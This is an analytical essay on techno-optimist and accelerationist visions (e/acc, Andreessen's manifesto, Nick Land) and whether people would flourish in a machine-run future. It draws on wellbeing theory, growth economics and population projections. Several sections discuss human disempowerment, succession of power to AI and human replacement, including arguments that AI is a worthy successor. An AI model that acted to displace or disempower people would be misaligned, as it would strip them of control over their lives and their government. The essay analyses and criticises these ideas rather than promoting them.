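# Techno-Optimist and Accelerationist Visions of the Future and Human Flourishing

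## The question and the terms it needs

Techno-optimism and accelerationism are two families of views about technology and the human future. Techno-optimists believe that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that societies should speed it up. Accelerationists want technology and capitalism to grow faster together, but they disagree about whether the purpose is to benefit people. In several influential visions from both families, advanced machines do most of the work, and in some they also hold most of the power. It is unclear whether people would still have a place in such a future and whether their lives would be good.

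Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, shows how widely the answers can differ. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, one of his posts lists four goals: to harness more energy, to increase human flourishing through population and economic growth, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can match people across all intellectual work), and to carry humanity beyond the Earth. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc and its rivals in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, both want humanity to flourish. He thinks they differ over how to measure progress.

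Critics describe the same movement as a plan to end the human species. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* concludes that if we take AGI seriously, "the aim is to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". It concedes that most of the movement is less explicit, and that many members use AGI as a political emblem.

Both descriptions fit Verdon's list. His supporters point to the goal of flourishing, and his critics think that the goal of AGI would undo it. The critics assume that AGI is possible and that machines which outdo people at every task would push people aside instead of serving them. In support of the second assumption, some of the people questioned for the Palladium essay argued that humans have benefited from technology only because they had a monopoly on intelligence. Verdon answers that the chains of events leading to doom usually contain at least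 one very unlikely step. The two sides therefore disagree partly about forecasts and partly about what is good for human beings, which forecasts can't settle.

### Techno-optimism and accelerationism

*Thoughts on techno-optimism*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, separates the "positive" belief that much useful technology remains to be discovered from the "normative" belief that new technology will make the world better. The essay gives the example of autonomous drones, predicting that they will advance hugely over the next decade but that armies will be their main users. Techno-optimism in the full sense requires the normative belief, and it usually includes the view that governments should remove obstacles to new technology. Its best-known statement is a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who, according to Fortune (2023), regards free markets as the most effective support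 for technology.

Accelerationism began in French philosophy of the 1970s, when Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the way past capitalism might be to push its tendencies further. The English philosopher Nick Land took up the idea at the University of Warwick in the 1990s but dropped the hope that people would gain from it. In the 2010s, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to turn the same forces to egalitarian ends such as freedom from work. E/acc is the most recent large branch. The word also names an unrelated movement of violent racists who want to hasten social collapse. Mind Matters (2026) credits the philosopher Vincent Lê of Monash University with distinguishing the two, and only the philosophical and technological movement is relevant here.

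The main texts appeared over almost four decades:

- 1988: the roboticist Hans Moravec publishes *Mind Children*.
- 1994: Land publishes "Meltdown".
- May 2022: Verdon and others launch e/acc.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- November 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies with "My techno-optimism" and the label d/acc.
- 2024: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Deep Utopia*, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publishes "Machines of Loving Grace".
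- January 2026: Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology".

### Three senses of "pro-human"

Defenders of a machine-run future often call it "pro-human", which can mean three things. In the present-people sense, a pro-human future is good for people now alive. In the species sense, it is good for the survival of humankind. In the values sense, it is faithful to human values, whatever kind of being holds them, so a civilisation of machines could qualify if it cared about truth, beauty and friendship.

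Suppose within twenty years machines cure most diseases and give everyone now alive a long, rich and contented life. People come to prefer machine companions to one another, and almost nobody has children. The last human being dies peacefully in 2200. A society of digital persons (minds that run on computers and have moral standing) carries on with science, music and love affairs. This future goes very well in the present-people sense and may go well in the values sense, but it fails completely in the species sense.

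A policy may also be pro-human in the species sense but bad for people now alive. For example, a world government might ban advanced AI for two centuries to protect the species, while people now alive die of illnesses that AI would have cured. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to policies of this kind. It argues against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. Because so little is known about the long-term effects of speeding up or slowing down AI, the author is reluctant to impose massive, concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full.

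The values sense is the hardest to test. People disagree about which values are the human ones, and a machine might act on them without having any conscious experience. It could compose music to the highest human standard while nobody, human or digital, enjoyed it. Anyone who calls a world without people pro-human therefore needs to explain whose values survive in it and who, if anyone, benefits.

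### Replacement, succession, disempowerment and augmentation

Discussions of these visions tend to conflate three outcomes. *Replacement* is the end or near-end of biological humanity, with artificial minds in its place. *Succession* is the passing of power and leadership from humans to AI. It can happen with or without extinction, since humans might live on for millennia under machine government. *Disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state while humans still exist.

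Succession and disempowerment often go together, but people can be disempowered without a successor. Verdon told Fridman that he considers the concentration of AI in the hands of a very few companies and officials one of the biggest existential risks. Most people would then lose their influence to a handful of others. Succession can also happen without a struggle. People might hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, and later find that they cannot take the decisions back.

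Attitudes to the replacement of humans also differ. *Unpicking Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the apparent complacency about human extinction that critics have found in e/acc from the belief that AI is the next step in human evolution. It describes the evolutionary belief as underdeveloped. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes people who are untroubled by human extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about within decades. It contrasts them with philosophical pessimists, who think human life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing, and radical environmentalists, who want to save the rest of nature from humans.

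Many techno-optimists prefer *augmentation*, in which people raise their own abilities with tools, drugs, implants or genetic changes and remain the ones who act. Verdon mentions Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, as a technology for merging with AI. Extreme augmentation is hard to distinguish from replacement. The Palladium essayist reports that some accelerationists expect "us" to survive by improving ourselves, and judges that this amounts to replacement. That judgment does not fit modest changes, since a person with a hearing implant is plainly the same person, but it is hard to reject for a being that shares no body, few memories and little psychology with anyone now alive. Philosophers have no agreed answer to where augmentation becomes replacement, which is a question about personal identity.

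### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person. They usually contrast it with wealth, which *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) classes as valuable only as a means to something else. A forecast of great abundance is therefore about means, and we need a view about ends to judge whether people in that future would flourish. *Well-Being* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) follows the standard division of these views into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, which goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The entry treats perfectionism as a way of explaining why things belong on the list. The capability approach has a separate origin in economics and political philosophy.

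**Hedonism** is the view that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the value of an experience depended mainly on its intensity and duration, so the value of a life is roughly the sum of intensity multiplied by time. If a fulfilling human life of eighty years is worth 100 units a year, or 8,000 in all, and a barely sentient oyster's life is worth 0.01 units a year, then an oyster that lives for more than 800,000 years has the better life. Some hedonists accept this awkward result. John Stuart Mill avoided it by adding quality as a third measure, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. Critics reply that Mill brought in a value other than pleasantness.

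A hedonist would require only that a machine-run future feel good to the people living in it. Who owns the machines and gives them orders would matter only if it affected how people felt. On this view, a population under permanent, kindly machine guardianship could do as well as any in history.

**Desire satisfaction.** Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. The view spread with welfare economics, because economists can observe choices more easily than pleasures. Its simplest forms have trouble with manufactured wants. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, which is painful if unmet. An addict with a steady supply satisfies a strong desire each day, so if more satisfaction always meant a better life, everyone would have a reason to start. Desire theorists therefore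 give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and many count only the desires that a person would have with full information. Even with these restrictions, the theory implies that counting the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns would be good for John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants to do that above all.

The machines would have to give people what they want, not just the impression of it. They should also avoid changing what people want, or at least not do so for convenience, since a system that can change desires could satisfy them by making people want what is easy to provide. And no machine can satisfy some wants. For example, a generous allowance will not satisfy a man who wants to support his family by doing work that others need.

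**Objective-list theories** hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge and friendship are common entries, and some philosophers add achievement and autonomy. The usual objection is that this is elitist, since it seems odd to tell a contented person that her life lacks something she doesn't want. Hybrid theorists answer it by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. A future that satisfied an objective-list theorist would need real friendships, real understanding, and something left for people to achieve after machines had surpassed them at everything.

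**Perfectionism.** Perfectionists explain the list by human nature. They hold that knowledge is good for us because acquiring it develops a human capacity. Aristotle argued that the human good lies in exercising reason well, and Thomas Hurka has revived the position in modern form. This emphasis on exercise makes perfectionism's standard harder to meet when machines do the work. A cure discovered by a machine helps patients as much as one discovered by a person, but it doesn't develop the minds of the researchers who would have looked for it. Augmentation also raises a puzzle for perfectionists, because changing human nature would change the standard for what is good for us.

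Proponents of the **capability approach** judge how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. Amartya Sen introduced the approach in his lecture "Equality of What?" (1979), and Martha Nussbaum developed it in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. They eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat, and that freedom is part of being well off. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's political and material environment. Sen also warned against relying on how satisfied people are, because those with few options learn to want little.

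On this account, people under machine rule would need real options, including a say in government and property of their own. A contented, well-fed population that could not change its circumstances would fall short of that standard. Of the five accounts, this one ties wellbeing most closely to power.

### The experience machine

The accounts agree about most ordinary lives, because people mostly enjoy getting what they want, and they want things such as friendship. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick devised a case on which they disagree. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you value for the rest of your life. You might seem to write a great novel or bring peace to the world. The machine never breaks down, and once inside, you would not know you were on it. Would it be good for you to plug in?

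A simple hedonist has to say yes if the machine yields more pleasure than the life outside. A desire theorist can say no, because someone who wants to write a novel wants to be the author of a real one, and the machine gives her only a hallucination of it. Objective-list theorists would add that the user has no real friends and holds false beliefs about almost everything. A perfectionist's answer would depend largely on whether the user still thinks and chooses or only seems to. A capability theorist would look at the options the user loses when she can no longer leave.

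Nozick thought that plugging in would be a serious mistake. He argued that we want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, and that the machine would also confine us to a reality made by humans. Verdon has a related worry about using pleasure to measure progress, since people with brain implants or an endless feed of short videos might feel good while their lives decay. He objects that such people are unproductive and will not last, whereas Nozick rejected the machine even though it was perfectly reliable.

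Hedonists reply that pleasure is hard to get by aiming at it. A chess player who thinks about her own enjoyment all evening enjoys the game less. People who believe that friendship and achievement matter in themselves will therefore probably have more pleasure than people who do not, and the intuition against the experience machine may be a useful habit of mind rather than evidence against hedonism. The *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the example. The strength of the objection also depends on how the machine works. If users can make genuine choices and meet other users in a shared virtual world, the conversations and perhaps the friendships are real, and an objective-list theorist has much less to object to.

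Another of Nozick's imagined machines is closer to full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task at lower cost than people. His "result machine" produces in the real world any result that you would have produced yourself. The novel or peace treaty it produces is real, but you didn't write or negotiate it. That is enough for someone who wanted only the result, but someone who wanted to write the novel herself has lost her chance. Nozick objected that such machines would live our lives for us. His argument doesn't apply to the many results that people would gladly leave to a machine, such as clean water and a working vaccine. It is strongest for activities that people value partly because they do them themselves.

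### Good for someone, or simply good

All five accounts concern what is good *for* a person. Some visions of the future rest instead on the idea that certain things are good whoever has them. G. E. Moore put this idea sharply in 1903, arguing that "good for me" adds nothing to "good". If I enjoy something, he held, either the pleasure is good or my having it is good. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry calls this too narrow because it leaves out how wellbeing matters to the person whose life it is.

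Two views differ on how to compare outcomes for whole populations. On the *impersonal view*, we judge an outcome by how much value it contains, whoever enjoys it. On the *person-affecting view*, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone in particular. The table shows three futures for a world of ten people, with each person's lifetime wellbeing as a number and zero as the point where a life stops being worth living.

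| Future | The ten people now alive | New digital persons | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 each | none | 800 | 80 |
| B | 50 each | 100 at 60 each | 6,500 | 59.1 |
| C | 10 each | 1,000 at 60 each | 60,100 | 59.5 |

Someone who holds the impersonal view and adds up wellbeing will rank C first and A last. Someone who holds the usual person-affecting view will reverse that order, because the ten living people each lose 30 units in B and 70 in C. The digital persons gain nothing compared with A, because in A they never exist and so cannot miss out. Someone who holds the impersonal view but averages wellbeing will rank A first and C slightly ahead of B, so the impersonal view does not by itself favour filling the universe with minds.

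Parfit showed that both views have problems. Suppose one policy leads to a generation with lives at 40, and another leads to a generation of entirely different people with lives at 80. The first policy seems clearly worse, but the person-affecting view has trouble explaining why, since the people at 40 would otherwise never have existed and so the policy is worse for nobody. Adding up totals ranks a billion lives at 1, each barely worth living, above ten million lives at 80.

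The argument that AI could be humanity's "worthy successor" depends on something like the impersonal view, because even a splendid new mind does not benefit the people it displaces. One can favor present people on person-affecting grounds, or one can accept the impersonal view but doubt, like the critic of longtermism on the Effective Altruism Forum, that anyone can predict the far future well enough to trade living people's interests for it.

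On both views as set out here, only wellbeing matters, a position philosophers call welfarism. Land and e/acc depart from it when they treat the growth of intelligence or energy use as the goal. For a welfarist, a galaxy full of machinery but with no conscious beings is worth no more than an empty one. People disagree about whether digital persons could have wellbeing and what it would consist in. Most philosophers think one account of wellbeing applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, but some, including Christine Korsgaard, think humans and other creatures may need different accounts.

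### Four questions for every vision

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular vision:

1. **Do humans continue to exist?** A vision that ends in replacement fails here, even when its machines are faithful to human values.
2. **Do they keep power over their lives?** This covers private choices as well as a share in government. People might keep their choice of home, work and company and lose all influence over the laws.
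3. **Do they have a secure claim on what the economy produces?** A claim is secure when those with power cannot withdraw it at will. Ownership on paper may be too little. The Palladium essayist describes modern owners as "an absentee nominal ownership class" and expects their role to be temporary.
4. **Are their lives good?** The answer depends on the account of wellbeing. A life of ease and amusement might satisfy a hedonist and disappoint a perfectionist, so anyone who promises that people will flourish has to specify what flourishing includes.

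## Andreessen's claim that a machine-driven economy serves people

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology and free markets serve people when left to reinforce each other. He co-founded Netscape, an early web-browser company, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that makes its money by investing in technology. He posted the essay on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. Much of it consists of short declarations that begin "We believe", of which the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113.

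Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a name he takes from Nick Land. Unlike Land, he thinks that people gain from it, and he writes that "it may be the most pro-human thing there is". His reasons are scattered across the essay, but they come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Growth is the source of what is good. A society that stops growing turns to fighting over fixed shares and then decays.
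2. Technology is the only lasting source of growth, because developed countries are losing population and natural resources have limits.
3. Free markets direct technology to what people want. High prices show entrepreneurs where to invest, and competition then passes most of the gains to customers.
4. People will always have paid work, however good the machines become, because human wants are infinite.
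5. Therefore the techno-capital machine is pro-human.

Andreessen's premises about growth, markets and work support the present-people sense of "pro-human" because they concern the living standards of people who buy and sell. His premise about technology explains where growth comes from but doesn't support any of the senses by itself. He supports the species sense with a separate prediction that abundance will let the population reach 50 billion or more. He says little about the values sense. He admires courage, free inquiry and "flourishing through excellence", but he wants people to have these virtues and never suggests that machines could carry them on without us.

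Early reviewers concentrated on the essay's politics. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejected Andreessen's claims that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that its followers are not utopians. The first claim is hard to accept because Andreessen's list of enemies includes central planning, "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the Precautionary Principle. Fortune observed that he mentions regulation only once, when he names "regulatory capture" as an enemy. A Gizmodo reviewer dismissed the essay as "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism". In the essay's defence, *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, a post on the newsletter Faster, Please!, accuses such reviewers of attacking a cartoon version of it. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent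 of the essay's 108 or so statements but objected to its accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival.

### Growth and how people rate their lives

Taken literally, the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" is false. People had friendship and music for hundreds of thousands of years while living standards barely moved. Andreessen also quotes the economist Paul Collier's milder remark that growth is "not a cure-all" but its absence is fatal. A defensible version of the premise is that growth gives people more of the means to a good life. Hardly anyone disputes this for a country where children die for lack of clean water, but economists have argued for fifty years about whether it still holds in rich countries.

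Richard Easterlin began the argument in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). He found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen between 1946 and 1970 even though incomes had. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. He explained it by arguing that people judge their income against their neighbours' and against what they have come to expect, so doubling everyone's income would not move anyone up relative to anyone else.

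Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disagreed in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). Using several decades of surveys from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries were clearly more satisfied on average, and they saw no income level beyond which the effect stopped. Satisfaction also tended to rise as a country's economy grew. They concluded that absolute income matters a good deal and that comparison with others matters less than Easterlin supposed. The United States was an exception, since its average happiness had not risen with its income.

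Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and recessions, which can look like a long-run effect if the data cover too few years. Over longer periods, in 37 countries, they found no link between how fast a country grew and how its people's satisfaction changed. Their later work on China, which bears more directly on Andreessen's claim, found that consumption per person rose about fourfold between 1990 and 2010, while life satisfaction fell and then only partly recovered. They connected the fall with rising unemployment and the loss of the old social safety net. If that is right, even very fast growth can fail to make people more content when it takes away their jobs and security.

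The dispute about trends is unresolved, but both camps accept that richer people are more satisfied than poorer ones in the same country. Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in satisfaction. On that pattern, $50,000 of growth could double the income of one person living on $50,000 a year or of fifty people living on $1,000, and each of them would gain about the same amount of satisfaction. Even on the evidence most favourable to Andreessen, then, the benefit of growth depends heavily on who receives it.

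Life satisfaction is also only part of flourishing. The Global Flourishing Study, led by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard and Byron Johnson of Baylor University, measures more of it. The polling company Gallup surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 202,898 people in 22 countries, and the researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years. Participants rate their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and financial security from 0 to 10. In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest overall average and Japan the lowest. People in richer countries tended to report more financial security and to rate their lives more highly, but they reported less meaning and rated their relationships and character lower.

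This doesn't show that wealth destroys meaning. The first results compare only 22 countries at one time, and people in different cultures may use a ten-point scale differently. Religion may also explain much of the pattern. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) found the same negative link between wealth and meaning in Gallup data from 132 countries, and the greater religiosity of poorer countries largely accounted for it. The results still count against the strong form of Andreessen's premise, that everything good comes from growth, because the richest countries trail on meaning, which most accounts of a good life include.

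### Who keeps the gains from new technology

The premise that technology is the lasting source of growth is close to the textbook view. Robert Solow estimated in 1957 that technical change, defined broadly enough to include better schooling, accounted for seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the rest to investment in more equipment. Andreessen leaves equipment off his list of sources, but economists generally agree that it can't sustain growth alone, because each extra machine of the same kind adds less than the last.

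To show that the gains reach ordinary people, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated the extra profit that firms earn by keeping part of the return from their innovations, both for American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 and for major industries separately. He reasoned that when productivity rises, profit margins should widen if innovators keep the gains, and prices should fall if they don't.

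Prices mostly fell, and customers received most of the benefit of innovation. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Nordhaus's research, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2 percent of the total benefit. Nordhaus calculated this figure from an initial share of about 7 percent, which competitors reduce by about 20 percent a year. At those rates, an innovator would keep 7 cents of each dollar of benefit at first, 5.6 cents a year later and less than 1 cent after ten years, while customers continued to benefit.

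Nordhaus meant this partly as a warning to investors. He imagined that "new economy" firms, with 5 percent of national output, raised their productivity growth from 5 to 15 percent a year and kept 90 percent of the benefit. Their value would then rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual increase in such firms' stock market value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only about 2 percent, almost none of the actual increase was justified.

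Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that competition has stopped innovators from keeping most of what they create. Andreessen goes further and calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic", by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the other 98 percent goes to everyone except the innovator, including landlords and the shareholders of other companies, and Nordhaus did not estimate how much reaches the poor. The figure also depends on how fast rivals catch up. If a few AI companies controlled scarce chips and data, so that their share shrank by 5 percent a year instead of 20, they would still keep more than 4 cents of each dollar after ten years. People also benefit from lower prices only if they have money to spend, and most households in the period Nordhaus studied got that money from work.

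### Wants without money

Sellers respond to what people will pay, which can differ greatly from what people need. Suppose a company sells time on a medical AI. A sick woman can offer $20 for an hour, and a healthy man who wants a new exercise plan can offer $200, so the company sells the hour to him. Andreessen describes a market as a willing buyer meeting a willing seller, with both gaining. That description fits this sale, but it omits the sick woman, who goes without the hour.

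The main objection to his argument is that growth has benefited most people partly because it required their work. Factory owners who wanted more output had to hire, and competition for workers pushed up wages. Workers could also strike, and governments relied on taxes on their pay. If machines could do the work, owners could expand without hiring, and all of these pressures would weaken together. Output and profits might grow faster than ever, with companies selling mainly to one another and to people who own property. The techno-capital machine would be running well by Andreessen's measures, but whether everyone else still benefited would depend on what they owned or what the state gave them.

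Andreessen sees "no conflict" between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, because markets produce the wealth that pays for it. But he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He writes that people are meant to be useful and productive, and a perfectionist might well agree. But this argument gives Andreessen no way to provide for people whose work nobody will buy, so he has to show that there won't be many of them.

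The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla is optimistic about abundance but does not expect the market to settle whether people benefit from it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports Khosla saying that Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 will come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In his view, people could have the technology for abundance and still go without, a possibility that Andreessen's premises leave out.

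### Infinite wants and new jobs

Andreessen replies that human wants have no limit, so demand has no limit and "job growth can continue forever". He can point to farming, which employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than one in fifty now. The descendants of those who left farming found work in factories, then offices, and many now do jobs that nobody in 1900 had thought of. He notes that in 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

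Unlimited wants imply unlimited demand for goods and services, but they imply unlimited demand for human work only if producing those goods and services takes people. When tractors replaced farm workers, people could move to jobs that tractors could not do. A machine that can learn any job would be able to do those jobs too, and it might be trained for a new occupation before any person was. The strength of Andreessen's reply therefore depends on whether machines will be able to do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

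Andreessen's second argument relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which he thinks guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Suppose that in a day a machine can write 100 legal briefs or cook 100 meals, and a person can write one brief or cook ten meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write a whole brief, while the person could write only a tenth of one. Both sides gain if the machine writes briefs, the person cooks, and they trade at any rate between a tenth of a brief and one brief per meal.

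The arithmetic is sound as long as machines are scarce. If their owners can cheaply build another machine to cook, they have little reason to pay a cook more than that machine would cost to run. By Ricardo's principle, some exchange would still benefit both sides, but the cook might not earn enough to live on.

Andreessen's own forecasts make this problem harder to resolve. In the manifesto he stresses "augmented intelligence", machines that make people more productive and so raise their wages. But on The a16z Show, his firm's podcast, he predicts AI coders and doctors better than the best human ones. An AI that helps a doctor read scans may well raise her pay, but one that outperforms the best doctors at everything they do would compete with her, unless patients prefer a human or the law requires one.

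### His replies since 2025

Andreessen has repeated his position several times as AI has improved, adding new arguments. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he called it an economic "fallacy" to think that AI could transform productivity and yet leave people "being poor and not having anything". He had explained his reasoning in a January 2025 statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Mr. „Tech-Optimist“ Marc Andreessen nennt Ängste vor KI-Arbeitsplatzverlusten „alles Fake“* gives in German translation. If AI makes wages collapse, he argued, productivity must have soared and the prices of goods and services must have fallen almost to zero.

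A household's living standard, though, depends on how far its income falls compared with the prices of the things it needs. Take a family that earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,500 on rent and $2,500 on everything else. Suppose its wages fall by 80 percent, to $800, while everything except housing becomes 95 percent cheaper. The rest of its spending then costs only $125, but it can no longer pay the rent. Landlords might lower rents if none of their tenants could pay, but they would have less reason to if the owners of machines wanted the same land for data centres or larger houses. Higher productivity raises average real income, but a person with no property and little work can fall far below the average.

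In January 2026 Andreessen told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that AI and robots are arriving just as population growth declines, and predicted that the remaining workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount" (*Marc Andreessen*, 2026). In the manifesto, he argues that new wants keep people employed. In the interview, he relies largely on a shortage of workers instead, which is in tension with his hope for 50 billion people.

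A labor shortage raises wages only where machines can't fill it. If a town has 100 jobs and 80 workers, employers bid against each other and wages rise. If a robot can do the same work for $5 an hour, employers don't have to offer a person much more than that, however few people are left. Andreessen's prediction is plausible for work that complements machines, such as repairing the robots or looking after people who want human company, but it would not hold for jobs that robots could do alone.

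In May 2026 he took a different line on Joe Rogan's podcast, describing programmers who each oversee "an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands. According to *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, he also said that a human graphic designer resents being asked to redo two weeks of work, whereas a bot apologises and tries again, never gets sick and "never files HR complaints". Common Dreams took this to mean that he regards human workers as an expendable nuisance. That is a hostile reading, since he also said that AI would give workers a "universal basic superpower", and the month before he had predicted a "massive jobs boom". But in his own example the client gains and the designer loses a commission. His argument that workers as a whole will benefit depends on the designer finding other work that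 a bot can't do as cheaply, and overseeing bots can be that work only while people do it better than bots.

Andreessen told Rogan that nearly all programmers who have become four times as productive are working more than before, though one might expect them to work a quarter of the hours. Silicon Valley calls someone who stays up all night coding with AI an "AI vampire". The longer hours fit his view that wants never run out. They also show that higher productivity does not automatically give people more free time, even when they are among those who gain most from it.

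### When machines make the choices

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen addresses the complaint that technology takes away people's choices because machines make decisions for them. He concedes that this is "undoubtedly true", but thinks the freedom created by material abundance more than makes up for it. Someone who no longer has to spend most of the day earning food and shelter can decide where to live, what to study and whether to take up religion or politics. Machines have already given many people this kind of freedom. A washing machine, for example, saves a family hours that someone, usually a woman, used to spend washing clothes by hand.

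However, he offers no way to measure the gains and losses, and he treats freedom as a single quantity in which one can offset the other. In Nussbaum's version of the capability approach, the capabilities are separate, and plenty of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. A man might gain leisure, with a hundred times as many films to choose from, but lose some control over his circumstances because he can't challenge an automated decision to refuse him a mortgage or end his benefits. The trade also depends on his sharing in the abundance. If he has neither work nor property, he may lose the choices and receive little in return.

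Andreessen's case for markets creates another problem for his answer. Following Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planning fails because the people closest to each decision have the relevant knowledge, so they should decide. If a handful of AI systems made most of a society's decisions about credit, hiring and medical care, they would centralise many of those decisions, even if private companies ran every system. He could reply that competition between AI companies would keep power dispersed and give people alternatives. But that would protect customers who could take their money elsewhere more than people whose only influence came from others needing their work.

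## The claim that more AI means more people

Andreessen's case that AI will be good for the human species depends on a prediction about population size. He thinks the planet is "dramatically underpopulated". Fortune reported that he believes its population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", and grow far beyond that once people settle other planets. His manifesto lists depopulation among the enemies of techno-optimism.

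Population growth is also one of e/acc's goals. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman read out the movement's call for "pro-population growth policies" and asked Verdon to expand on it. Verdon described civilisation as a system of people, technology, capital and ideas that seeks to grow. He didn't mention births or explain which policies would raise them.

In 2022 Elon Musk called population collapse a bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, and in 2024 he predicted at least 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040. These robots would add workers, but they would increase the population only if robots count as people.

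AI would bring about a much larger human population only if it raised the number of people the Earth can support and people then had enough children to reach that number.

### Room for 50 billion

Technology has raised the limit on population before. In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil estimated that about two-fifths of humanity depended on food grown with it. AI might help engineers do something similar with cheap energy, desalinated water and indoor farms. There is enough space for 50 billion people. Spread over all land outside Antarctica, they would live at about 370 per square kilometre, and the Netherlands already has more than 500. But much of that land is desert or mountain, and the Dutch import much of their food and animal feed.

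Food is a harder problem. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a news agency report from July 2026, cites experts who think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions but not under present ones. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research adds that production and consumption matter more than the number of people, since the richest tenth account for about half of all resource use. Feeding and housing 50 billion people at a high standard would therefore require technology that doesn't exist yet. Andreessen expects AI to provide it, and no law of physics rules that out.

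### How long it would take

The link from AI to births is much weaker. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the probability that the world's population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. According to IISD, women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990.

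Even that may be too high. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) describes an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They point out that recent data from 37 countries show about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent.

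A calculation shows how far these trends are from Andreessen's figure. In a country with low child mortality, a population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can have children. Each generation, the population is multiplied by the number of children per woman divided by 2.1. The table starts from 8.2 billion people and assumes 30-year generations.

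| Children per woman | Change per generation | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | × 1.43 | 50 billion after about 150 years |
| 2.5 | × 1.19 | 50 billion after about 310 years |
| 2.1 | × 1.00 | stays at 8.2 billion |
| 1.6 | × 0.76 | 4.1 billion after about 76 years |

To reach 50 billion by about 2176, women would have to return immediately to a fertility rate last seen in the 1990s and maintain it for five generations. This calculation leaves out momentum. A young population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls because many girls are still reaching childbearing age, which is why the UN expects growth until the 2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also put the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.2, since more children die in poor countries. That higher replacement rate would make growth slower and decline faster.

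AI might instead increase the population by lengthening lives, without extra births. About 130 million babies are now born each year. If that number held steady, the population would eventually settle at 130 million times the average lifespan in years, so a population of 50 billion would require an average lifespan of about 385 years.

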